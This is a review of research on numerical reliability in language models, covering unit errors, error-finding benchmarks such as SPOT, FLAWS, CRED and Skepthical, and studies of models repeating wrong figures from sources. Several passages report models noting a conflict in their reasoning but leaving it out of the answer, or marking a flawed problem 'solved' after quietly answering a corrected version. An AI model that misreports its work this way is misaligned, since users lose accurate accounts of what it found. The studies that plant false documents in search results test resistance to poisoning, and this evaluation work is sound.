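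One way to check for conversion errors is to ask a question again with its quantities in different forms. In a follow-up on easier problems, this produced 122 disagreements among a model's answers, only one of which pointed to a real error.

Models can be less accurate with less familiar units. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025), seven open models averaged 62.5% on questions about fiscal data in US dollars, 53.1% in euros and 38.7% in local currencies. These models are now old, but an assistant that reads foreign documents faces the same kind of task.

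### Clinical calculators and the limits of code

Medical calculations combine all these steps. In MedCalc-Bench, a model must use a patient's notes to work out a value that doctors normally get from a calculator. The benchmark has 1,100 questions, 20 for each of 55 calculators (*Medmarks*, 2026). Some calculators add up points for symptoms or risks, and others use an equation. For equations, an answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference.

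Models that had to remember the formula and do the arithmetic themselves did poorly. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, gives a best score of 34.8% on one public leaderboard. When he supplied the formulas, a mid-range model, GLM-4.6V, improved from 51.9% to 81.5%. He then gave the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had failed with its best prompt to GPT-5.2, which could also search and use tools, and it solved 140. If GPT-5.2 could also solve every question that GLM-4.6V had solved, it would score about 95%.

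Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 errors in the program that produces the reference answers. One formula multiplied by a conversion factor where it should have divided. Another used a factor of 0.13 for fentanyl patches instead of 2.4, which made the result about 18 times too small. A model that calculated correctly could therefore lose points.

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these tests, separated reading from calculation. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each medical calculator, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, extracted the inputs from the patient notes. Qwen3-8B got 97.5% of the inputs right, but only 86.7% of the final answers were correct.

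Small reading errors would add up to most of that gap. The 55 calculators have 328 required inputs, or about six each. If each input is right 97.5% of the time and errors are independent, all six are right 86% of the time (0.975⁶). The real errors won't be fully independent, and some wrong inputs don't change the answer. But Zhong and colleagues also attribute the remaining failures mainly to extraction and to the benchmark's answer-format rules.

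Running code removes arithmetic errors, but like a unit check, it doesn't verify its inputs, so it can't correct a unit that the model has misread. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026), the remaining failures included unit conversions that the models had invented for the inputs they were given. A library of validated calculators correctly solved all 440 cases it covered, since the model had no conversions to make up.

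### How models represent numbers

One possible cause of such errors is the way a model splits numbers into tokens. If a model groups digits in threes from the left, it receives 42000 as "420" and "00", and 420000 as "420" and "000", so the two numbers differ only in how many zeros the second token contains. Atta-Duncan reviews earlier work in which Singh and Strouse (2024) found that the grouping of digits affects accuracy in arithmetic, and McLeish and colleagues (2024) improved a model's arithmetic by giving it information about each digit's position.

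Models may also represent a number digit by digit, as Levy and Geva concluded in 2025 from experiments on models' internal activity. A mistake in one digit could then produce a number that looks similar but has a very different value. Other experiments have found signs that models represent a number's approximate size, which would help them tell a million from a billion but not 510 from 520.

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as whether 110 centimetres or 1.2 metres is longer. The models seemed to weigh two separate clues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, instead of converting both quantities to the same unit as a person would. In this example the clues conflict, because 110 is larger than 1.2 but a metre is larger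 than a centimetre.

Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict which answer one model would favour when two lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. The true ratio of the lengths explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preferences, while the two clues explained 76%. When the researchers altered the parts of the models' internal activity that corresponded to each clue, the answers shifted in the expected direction, which makes it more likely that the models use the clues.

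But these shortcuts don't explain errors of scale well. Accuracy fell mainly when the quantities were close and stayed high when they were far apart, so even a small model should usually detect a thousandfold difference between two figures if it has both and has read them correctly. The evidence on tokens is also indirect. Atta-Duncan did not vary how the models split numbers into tokens, and Mistral Small 4's errors look more like a skipped conversion than a lost group of zeros.

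### Consistency and scanned tables

An assistant that reads hundreds of figures has to be right almost every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this kind of reliability with 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same models averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which required them to answer each of the four variants correctly four times, for 16 correct answers out of 16. On the stricter score, GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon from 95.6% to 80.5%.

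These results overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools and kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. But the results do show where the models are weak. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and reading text in images was among the models' weakest skills, although people found it easy. More reasoning raised the strict score for reading text in images by an average of only 5.7 percentage points, compared with 28.5 for following precise instructions about text.

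*HumanSightBench* (2026) also lists reading text in images among the abilities that remain difficult. Before its developers added GPT-6 Astra, eight models all failed the same 16% of its 2,876 items on each of three attempts.

Neither benchmark measures how accurately models read scanned tables, but reading them requires similar skills. A model has to read small, sometimes blurred digits, see the decimal points, and follow a row across the page to the correct column. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, 40% of the failures they examined were near misses, with an answer off by one or wrong in a single element. A similarly small mistake in reading a table, such as missing one decimal point, is enough to cause a magnitude error.

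Reading a table twice would catch only some of these errors. About half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it got right only some of the time. Using a second model may not help, because different models often failed on the same question. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. If the publisher also offers the table as a spreadsheet, the assistant can use that instead of the image.

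## How many planted numerical errors do models find when asked to check a document?

A model can read a figure correctly without noticing that it is wrong. To measure how often models notice, researchers plant errors in claims or documents, or collect mistakes people have already found, and ask models to find them. The best recall on whole documents has ranged from 21% to 99% across tests. Newer models account for part of that range, but the tests also differ in their errors, instructions and scoring.

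### Altered numbers in single claims

The simplest test gives a model one claim and the evidence to check it against. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) altered the numbers in 260 true claims and 604 false ones from fact-checking organisations, but left the evidence unchanged. A true claim with a wrong number became false, so the model should have rejected it. In one example, the model accepted an altered claim that gave a company's revenue as "fifty million dollars", although the evidence gave it as 5,000,000 dollars.

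With plain instructions and no examples, eight models rejected 79% to 97% of the claims in which a random number had replaced the true one. They rejected 56% to 86% of the claims that gave a wrong value in words, as in the revenue example. Most models accepted about as many true claims with the correct number in words as in digits, so spelling out the number wasn't the main obstacle. Some of the wrong values in words, such as "fifteen" for 12, may have been closer to the truth than the random numbers were.

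The random numbers always had as many digits as the originals, so a whole number could never be off by a factor of ten. The models' best results are therefore little evidence of how well they catch magnitude errors. The wrong values written in words include at least one tenfold error, but the results combine such errors with smaller ones.

A model can also score well on altered claims by rejecting too many claims. GPT-5 caught the most wrong values written in words (86%), but it also rejected 24% of unaltered true claims. When Aarnes and Setty then showed some models examples of altered claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning caught 87% of the wrong values written in words, up from 83%, but its false alarms on unaltered true claims rose from 28% to 37%.

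In all these cases the evidence was right and the claim was wrong, so the test doesn't cover inherited errors.

### Errors in whole papers

A model checking a whole document isn't told which numbers to compare. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test built from 91 real errors in 83 recent papers. It includes only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that a reader could identify from the paper alone. The multiplication error in the black plastic study would have met both conditions. Of the 91 errors, 37 were faulty equations or proofs, 27 were reused or manipulated images, and 18 were mismatches between values in the text, tables and figures.

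Each model had to list every error it found and its location. It got credit only if the location matched that of a known error and another model confirmed that both descriptions referred to the same error. OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, averaged 21.1% recall over eight runs, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall was 10.1%, and no other model exceeded 6%. Running o3 four times and combining the results would have raised its recall to about 38%.

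The mix of errors strongly affected these scores. In four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the faulty equations and none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated images. o3 could have scored much higher on a version of SPOT without images.

Real errors are slow to collect, so *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used errors written by models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 inserted 713 errors into papers from a machine learning conference. Each error undermined one of the paper's main claims, and the researchers filtered out trivial changes. Models then returned a ranked list of suspicious passages for each paper. GPT-5 did best, with the error in its first ten passages for 39.1% of the papers and in its first three for 19.2%. Someone who checked all ten passages for every paper would still have missed most of the errors.

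*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) describes FIND, a test in which experts planted one inconsistency by hand in each long technical document. GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies. It also found some that nobody had planted. The researchers judged 136 of its 196 suggestions on 50 preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) to be real inconsistencies that the preprints' authors had missed.

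GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 64% on the other. Its abilities were presumably much the same on both, so most of the difference must come from the documents, the errors and the scoring.

*PRISMM-Bench* (2025) uses 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers had flagged in 353 papers. In one task, a model chooses the correct description of an inconsistency from four options, so guessing would give 25%. The 21 models scored between 27.8% and 53.9% on the benchmark. A model can choose the right description without being able to find the problem unaided, so these scores don't measure recall.

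### From 30% to 99% on one test

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested old and new models on the same benchmark, so their results are better evidence of progress. They study papers that evaluate policies such as taxes and subsidies, and wrote CRED, a catalogue of the errors such a paper might contain.

The first reasoning models, from about eighteen months before the study, found around 30% of the planted errors. By February 2026 the best models found about 83%, and in July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half the errors also fell about 90-fold within a year.

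The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error. Recall fell when a paper contained several, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had not yet run all the newest models on papers with two errors. They measured precision with an earlier system, Codex 5.5, so they have no false-alarm rate to match the 99%. The models' confidence scores were too unreliable to show which papers a person still needed to check.

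*Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports that 15 models found between 53% and 99% of methodological errors in clinical trials, such as biased ways of assigning patients to groups. Human reviewers had found about 27%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, and two other Claude models graded the answers. The result suggests that CRED's 99% isn't specific to economics, but the test didn't measure whether a model would notice a wrong unit.

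| Test | Errors | What counts as finding one | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT | Real errors that the authors acknowledged | The right location and the same error | o3, 21.1% |
| FLAWS | Planted by models to undermine a main claim | One of ten suggested passages contains it | GPT-5, 39.1% |
| FIND | Planted by experts in long documents | The model recovers the planted inconsistency | GPT-5, 64% |
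| CRED | Errors from a catalogue for policy research, one per paper | The model detects the error | Codex 5.6 Sol, 99% |

The scores rise down the table, but they can't be compared directly because the errors and the scoring change from row to row along with the model. The increase from 39.1% to 64% doesn't show progress between models, since both scores are from GPT-5. Within CRED, recall rose from about 30% to 99%, so models did improve. It is uncertain how much of that improvement applies to wrong numbers, because the 99% covers the whole catalogue of errors.

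### 357 errors in 30 preprints

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, report results for numerical errors separately and also measure false alarms. They used 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, all posted after the tested models' training data ended. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered copies. Every altered copy contained four planted errors, one each in the numbers, the mathematics, the citations and the general content. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once at each level of severity (subtle, clear and blatant). The total was 357 errors, 12 for each paper except one that had too few equations for the mathematical errors.

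A subtle numerical error changed a ratio in the abstract from 0.34 to 0.35, while the body still gave 0.34. A clear one changed 290,000 galaxies to 29,000 in the body but not in the abstract. A blatant one changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140 in the abstract, although a table in the paper listed 14. The clear and blatant errors are both off by a factor of ten, so the severity levels are only a rough guide to the size of an error.

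The citation errors misreported another paper's findings. For instance, one changed a quoted result from 14.3% to 16.5%, and another reversed a conclusion by calling an upper limit on energy a lower limit.

Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve systems. Three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each read the paper in a single call, with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or almost 6,000 words of instructions on what to check and how. Claude Code, a coding agent running on Opus 4.7, got the same two prompts but could also run programs and download papers. Three other systems were publicly available AI reviewers.

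The twelfth was the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which has a separate module for each of the four types of error. In the numerical module, two models independently list statements to check, such as a total or a percentage, and quote the passage containing each number. A program keeps only the statements both models agree on. A third model then reads each passage and reports the number it finds, without seeing the number the others reported. If all three match, ordinary code does the arithmetic. Finally, another model reads the whole paper for contradictions between distant passages and for errors the earlier steps missed.

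This procedure guards against misreadings that could cause false alarms, but it also limits Skepthical's code to checking the numbers that two models selected.

### Numerical errors and the effect of the prompt

The table gives each system's recall for numerical and citation errors. It leaves out two small open models trained to review papers, which found at most 7% of the numerical errors and none of the citation errors.

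| System | Numerical, astrophysics | Numerical, machine learning | Citation, astrophysics | Citation, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 80% | 80% | 22% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 80% | 91% | 18% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 56% | 56% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 79% | 84% | 21% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 13% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
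| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 58% | 58% | 11% | 27% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 42% | 42% | 9% | 16% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 91% | 87% | 27% | 60% |
| Skepthical | 80% | 91% | 47% | 53% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 53% | not tested | 9% | not tested |

In the astrophysics papers, Claude Code found 41 of the 45 numerical errors (91%) with the long prompt and 42% with the short prompt, using the same model and tools. This was partly because the long prompt led it to write and run 21 longer Python scripts, whereas with the short prompt it read each paper and replied without running any.

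The short prompt is a request for a referee report and doesn't mention checking numbers. Some of the low scores may therefore be partly due to models detecting errors but leaving them out of the report, as a referee might do with a small slip in the abstract. An earlier experiment by Liu and Shah, which Xi and colleagues describe, supports this explanation. GPT-4 struggled to find planted flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them, but did better when asked specifically to look for errors.

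Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that named the four types of error and gave a brief example of each. With it, Opus 4.7 found 87% of the numerical errors in astrophysics and GPT-5.5 found 89%, both somewhat more than with the 6,000-word prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 29%, half its score with the longer prompt.

However, the models raised many more false alarms on those papers with the shorter prompt. With that 471-word prompt, 17% to 27% of the three models' flags on the clean astrophysics copies were clearly false, compared with 3% to 6% with the long prompt. Most of the extra false alarms concerned mathematics. On machine learning papers, the false-alarm rates were similar with both prompts.

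Tools helped on astrophysics papers when the prompt was long. Moving from a single call to Claude Code raised recall for numerical errors from 79% to 91%, and it also helped with mathematical errors. There was no significant gain on machine learning papers, which contain less mathematics and fewer numbers to check. With the short prompt on astrophysics papers, Claude Code found fewer numerical errors than a single call to the same model. It had access to Python but apparently never ran it.

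### Citation errors and forced retrieval

Citation errors were much harder to find in astrophysics. Skepthical found 47% of them, and none of the other eleven systems found more than 27%. Skepthical is the only one that always downloads cited papers and compares them with the claims. Claude Code could also download them, but according to its logs, it never did so on the astrophysics papers.

Even Skepthical missed more than half, mostly because it never selected the faulty claim for checking. To limit the cost, its citation module picks at most ten claims per paper, one for every 10,000 characters, and then up to three more that look suspicious. This module identified 11 of the 21 citation errors that Skepthical found, and the other ten appeared elsewhere in the review. Similarly, the module for numerical errors identified 27 of the 36 that Skepthical found and missed the other nine because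 it hadn't selected the statements.

On machine learning papers, reading the sources gave no advantage. Skepthical found 53% of the citation errors, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each found 58% in a single call without opening any of the cited papers. To find out why, Zubeldia and colleagues sorted the planted citation errors. A reader familiar with the field could reject 14 of the 45 in machine learning without opening the source, for example because the text credited a well-known method to the wrong paper. The same was true of only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics.

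That explains about a quarter of the single-call models' improvement. The rest came from higher recall within each group of errors, including errors that seemed to require the cited paper to catch. The models apparently have better knowledge of the machine learning literature than of astrophysics. A research assistant working on a town's water supply is probably closer to the astrophysics case, since a model is unlikely to have memorized the contents of a municipal document.

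These errors are also the reverse of inherited ones, since the cited paper was right and the text misreported it.

### Combining checkers, false alarms and limits

Students inspecting spreadsheets in groups tended to miss the same errors, and so did small models making Fermi estimates. By contrast, whether Skepthical found a numerical or citation error in astrophysics was almost unrelated to whether Claude Code with the long prompt found it (a correlation of about 0.04). If their misses were fully independent, the two together would find roughly 98% of the numerical errors (missing 0.20 × 0.09, or about 2%) and 61% of the citation errors. These estimates are rough because there were only 45 errors of each type. Combining the two systems would also combine their false alarms, and would cost about $4 per paper.

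Most systems raised few false alarms on the clean copies. Judges called three of Skepthical's 106 flags on the 15 astrophysics papers (2.8%) clearly false, and four of its 99 flags on the machine learning papers (4.0%). These rates count only clearly false flags, so they don't show how many of the others an expert would confirm. Flags on mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

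Language models also judged whether a review had found each planted error, by a vote among three models from different companies. One of the researchers judged 132 cases from a single paper without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with them in 127. In the other five, the models had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published recall may be slightly too high. The researchers found no sign that the judges favoured systems built on models from their own company.

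Each field is represented by 15 papers of at most 20 pages, all posted on one day, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The researchers were also evaluating their own product, Skepthical, though they fixed its configuration before the astrophysics papers appeared. On those papers, Skepthical found 70.6% of all errors, more than GPT-5.5 with the long prompt (61.3%) but not significantly more than GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt (68.9%). Models newer than the three tested are now available and may well do better.

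### Unit and magnitude errors in these tests

At least three of the tests contain unit or magnitude errors. NumPert and Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark both include tenfold errors, but neither reports recall for them separately. The third, *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026), has 390 of its 5,940 examples in a category called "Unit & Measurement". Models have to classify the inconsistency in a passage, which is probably easier than finding an unannounced error in a long report. SPOT has no category for units, and the headline scores for FLAWS, FIND and CRED combine all kinds of errors. The closest thing to a separate result is still the best model's 45% on unit mismatches in SpreadsheetBench 2.

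Zubeldia and colleagues classed "order-of-magnitude mismatch" as one of three kinds of blatant numerical error. In their analysis by severity, GPT-5.5 with the short prompt found 42% of the subtle numerical errors in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning, but 100% of the blatant ones in both fields. It must therefore have found every order-of-magnitude mismatch that the analysis covered. Each of the 30 papers had only one blatant numerical error, so there can't have been many mismatches, about ten if the three kinds were equally common. Other systems did worse, and on average the ten stronger ones found 72% of the blatant numerical errors in astrophysics.

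Dimensional errors were rarer still. They were one of three kinds of blatant mathematical error, and were planted only in astrophysics papers because equations in machine learning often have no physical units. In one, the researchers added a term with the dimension of mass to an otherwise dimensionless equation. Skepthical's mathematical module uses Pint to check for such errors, but it identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that the system found in astrophysics. The models that read the whole paper found most of the others.

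The published examples of tenfold errors all conflict with something else the checker can see. For example, an abstract gives 140 galaxies where the table gives 14, and a claim gives fifty million where the evidence gives five million. The error in the black plastic study also conflicted with something visible, but the Cerrillos endnote did not. A model could do very well on these tests and still have no reason to question that endnote.

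## Do models repeat a wrong figure that a source supplies?

People usually ask a research assistant a question, such as how much water a town uses, without asking it to check the sources. To study this, researchers give a model a question and a document containing a wrong answer, then count how often the model repeats the wrong answer.

### ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, first without a document and then with one. For the doses, records and news, they replaced the number in the document with each of ten wrong ones in turn, ranging from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The standard prompt simply told the models to use the retrieved document to answer the question.

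The study's main measure, context bias, is the probability that a model answers wrongly when given a wrong document, if it answered correctly without the document. On questions they had answered correctly on their own, GPT-4o gave the document's wrong answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both models took the document's answer about 90% of the time, so Opus's lower rate didn't come from ignoring documents in general.

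The paper also reports a context bias of 30.4% for GPT-4o and 15.7% for Claude Opus. For all six models, this rate is half the one above, probably because it is a share of a larger pool in which half the cases had a correct document.

The further a document's number was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. For example, GPT-4o answered that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 20 milligrams (the correct answer was 30 milligrams). It switched to the document's figure when that was 30 or 45, but kept 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. Models also adopted the document's answer more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own.

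One of the published examples has an error in the answer key. It gives the Olympic record for men's 10,000-metre speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require an average speed of about 730 kilometres an hour. The key apparently omits the minutes. GPT-4o accepted the version that was supposed to be ten times too high, 8 minutes 10 seconds, which is closer to a time that a person could skate.

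ClashEval has two limits as a guide to inherited errors. It tests errors only up to tenfold, so it can't show what models do with a thousandfold one. Its measure of context bias also covers only questions that the model could answer correctly without a document. GPT-4o could do that for 58% of the drug questions but only 9% of the news questions, and a question about a town's water use is probably more like the news questions.

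Assistants also tend to read more than one document. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents, GPT-4o took the wrong answer in 38% of cases, down from 58%, though it also relied slightly less on correct documents.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, using 14 newer models that could search the web. They altered the search results for 418 factual questions, for instance to name a former German chancellor as the current one. On average, models adopted a plausible wrong answer from the results 56.4% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without searching. For four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6), the rate was 33% to 40% on a subset of the questions.

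Those rates fall within the range that Wu and colleagues found in 2024, but the newer test was harder in one respect, because all the relevant search results gave the same wrong answer. Many of the wrong answers had once been right, and trusting a search over a model's memory is reasonable for questions such as who holds an office. Even so, models abandoned correct answers more than half the time on facts that never change. All 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth before searching, but several switched to Albert II afterward.

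The same study comes closest to testing magnitude errors. The models used a program to do arithmetic, and Yang and colleagues multiplied or divided its results by a hidden factor. Models repeated 35.5% of the results that were off by up to a factor of two, and 24.5% of those off by a factor of between two and about a hundred. Roughly half of the larger errors were tenfold or more. Models were therefore less likely to repeat larger errors, as in ClashEval, though the rate for these errors ranged from 0.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 54.7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Most of the models could do most of these calculations without the program, and half of the altered results also had the wrong sign, which should have made them easier to spot.

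A model's prior knowledge makes a large difference to whether it repeats a source's error. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models false passages about events before and after their training data ended. The last column of the table shows the results when a prompt told the models to assess whether the passage was reliable, and then either answer from it or decline to answer.

| Model | False answers adopted, earlier events | False answers adopted, later events | Earlier events, told to check the passage |
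|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 91.6% |

A prompt that told models to check made them repeat more false answers about earlier events, because it also told them to rely on the passage. Lai and Huang separated the two instructions on 902 questions about later events. Models adopted more false answers when told to give the passage priority, and fewer when the instruction to check was added. Another prompt, which warned that passages might mislead and told the models to put their own knowledge first, recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers lost with the checking prompt. But that prompt can't do much for figures the model has never seen, and most inherited errors are probably in such figures.

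### False conclusions in long reports

A research assistant has more chances to catch a false claim than a model that answers from one passage, because it keeps searching and taking notes before it writes. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether this helps. They gave 100 research tasks to two open-source assistants, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. Among the sources, they placed documents that supported a false conclusion. They counted a failure only when the report endorsed that conclusion as its own.

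Without those documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one document, an average of 54.7% did. With three, the share rose to 61.0%, and adding more didn't raise it further. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, the share was 27% with one document and 54% with three.

Further research helped somewhat. The open-source assistants adopted the false documents' conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw the documents before starting their research, compared with 85.5% when they saw them just before writing.

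The models could recognise these documents as misleading when asked. Zhu and colleagues had five models with search tools judge each document, and kept only those that all five found misleading. Three of the five also ran the assistants, so the assistants adopted conclusions from documents that their own models had identified as misleading in a separate check. Because the documents were selected this way, the check doesn't show how often models recognise false documents in general.

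Zhu and colleagues then tried two kinds of check on DeerFlow. Before the research, they told the assistant to treat what it found as unverified until other evidence supported it. After the research, a second agent running on the same model checked the finished report claim by claim.

| Check | Reports adopting the false conclusion, by model |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37–57% |
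| Second agent after the research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using both checks worked best for two of the models. For Intern-S1-Pro, using both gave 62%, slightly worse than using either alone. The second agent searched the same collection of sources, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation. Hao's corroboration of the Cerrillos figure may have had the same weakness.

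These documents argued for a false conclusion throughout, but a source with an inherited error is often correct apart from one number. The adoption rates may therefore not apply to unit errors. A checker has less to notice when only one unit is wrong, but other facts in the document may contradict it.

### From one agent's claim to another's fact

Many research assistants are teams of agents. One agent might summarise web pages, another turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator write the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) took from the reports of three such systems sentences that the citations didn't support, and traced the faults to the agents that had introduced them.

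Agents that summarised one document at a time did well, with mistakes in only 0.9% of their sentences in one system, MS-Agent. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that combined several documents into notes made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences, counting missing citations as well as invented content. In one case, an agent invented a claim while summarising search results, and the note-taking agent and the orchestrator both passed it on faithfully. In another, unsupported statistics reached the final report word for word, along with a citation that did not support them. In both cases, later agents inherited the errors from earlier ones.

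Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator excerpts from the original pages instead of notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of claims supported by their cited sources from 64.5% to about 70%. This measure doesn't cover errors in the sources themselves, but excerpts might still help with inherited errors because they preserve clues that a summary may drop, such as the decimals in the Cerrillos table.

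Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, studied 2,790 runs by assistants built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Experts found at least one harmful error in 67.7% of the runs. Even when the final answer was correct, 36.9% of runs contained an error. The assistants often accepted a claim on weak evidence and later treated it as established. Errors were much more frequent per step when the assistants made decisions or wrote the final answer than when they searched for information.

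Finding the origin of an error afterwards is difficult. Wang and colleagues gave four models the records of 1,000 runs and asked them to mark the errors. The models identified the first error in only 10% to 16% of the runs. The researchers' own system, which lists each claim, the evidence for it and the later steps that use it, reached 24% with the best model. This list would show every calculation that depends on a wrong figure, but the system would probably rate the figure as well supported, because a source in the record states it directly.

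### Objections to faulty premises

A wrong figure can also come from the user's question. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, identical except that one request in each pair contained a faulty premise. Without being asked to look for faults, the models flagged 49.5% of the faulty premises and wrongly flagged only 0.55% of the sound requests, so they could probably have flagged more requests without raising many false alarms.

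Models differ widely in how often they make up answers to questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model that runs on users' own devices did this for 69% of 110 such questions, while a comparable Gemma model did it for about 26%.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) used 30 problems that each contained one impossible value or assumption, along with a valid version of each. In one flawed problem, a beam rests on a surface that can push it up but not pull it down. The problem gives a gauge reading of 2.84 millimetres downward at the beam's left end, but the other data imply that this end rises by 3.49 millimetres. Models had to end every reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

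Three of the 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol, rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but 11 then answered a corrected version of the problem and marked it "solved". In five of those 11, the correction appeared only in the prose, where an engineer reading the full reply would see it but a program that read only the status and the numbers would miss it.

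The wording of the status also mattered. Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 flawed problems, compared with 12 in a run with the old wording at about the same time and 23 to 29 in earlier runs. Opus 4.8 rejected 30 instead of 9, but it solved only 19 valid problems, down from 24. A research assistant might similarly report more doubts about figures if its notes had a field for them, though it might do its other work less well.

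Other researchers have also found that models can mention a conflict in their reasoning but leave it out of their answer. In an example from *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned that a problem gave conflicting amounts of yarn, but its answer didn't. When two Qwen models repeated wrong results in the arithmetic experiment by Yang and colleagues, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of those cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%.

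### Three explanations

One explanation is that models defer to what a document or tool gives them. In Lai and Huang's experiment, telling models to put the passage first had this effect. Six models repeated 40.2% of the wrong arithmetic results when the results came from a program they had called, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same results in the prompt. The models' access to tools also differed between the two conditions, so deference may not explain the whole gap. With web search, the rates were similar however the information arrived.

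Another explanation is that the model doesn't know the right answer. This fits the finding that models adopt wrong answers much more often for events after their training. But it can't explain why models abandon correct answers they had just given, or why they state the right value in their reasoning and then report the wrong one.

Models may also repeat a wrong figure because nothing prompts them to check it. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added made-up facts to school mathematics problems. When a question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for a total in dollars, a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied by three and answered $42. The problem didn't support either fact, but the second could be used in a calculation. Across four small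 models, such usable facts lowered the rate of objections by 8 to 30 percentage points.

Madiraju concludes that these models mainly check whether they have enough information to answer, and less often check whether that information is supported. If research assistants do the same, a figure without a unit might prompt a check, but "5,097,946 litres" would not, because it supplies everything the division needs. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore recommends a separate step that looks for conflicts and leaves a person to resolve them.

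All three explanations may be partly right, but each has a different remedy. A different prompt may reduce deference, a compulsory step can add the missing check, and a model that lacks knowledge needs another source. The second explanation only partly fits the Cerrillos figure, because a model could reject that figure without knowing how much water the municipality uses. None of these experiments separately measured how models treat a figure they can't recall but could easily estimate.

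### The case for repeating the source

A model is often right to repeat a source. Someone who asks what a contract or municipal document says wants its contents, even if they are wrong. Madiraju points out that accepting a premise is also normal in conversation, and that nobody had told the models to reject facts that appeared only in the question. Some tests even reward repeating a source, such as FaithEval, which Lai and Huang describe as giving a model a good score for following a passage that contradicts known facts.

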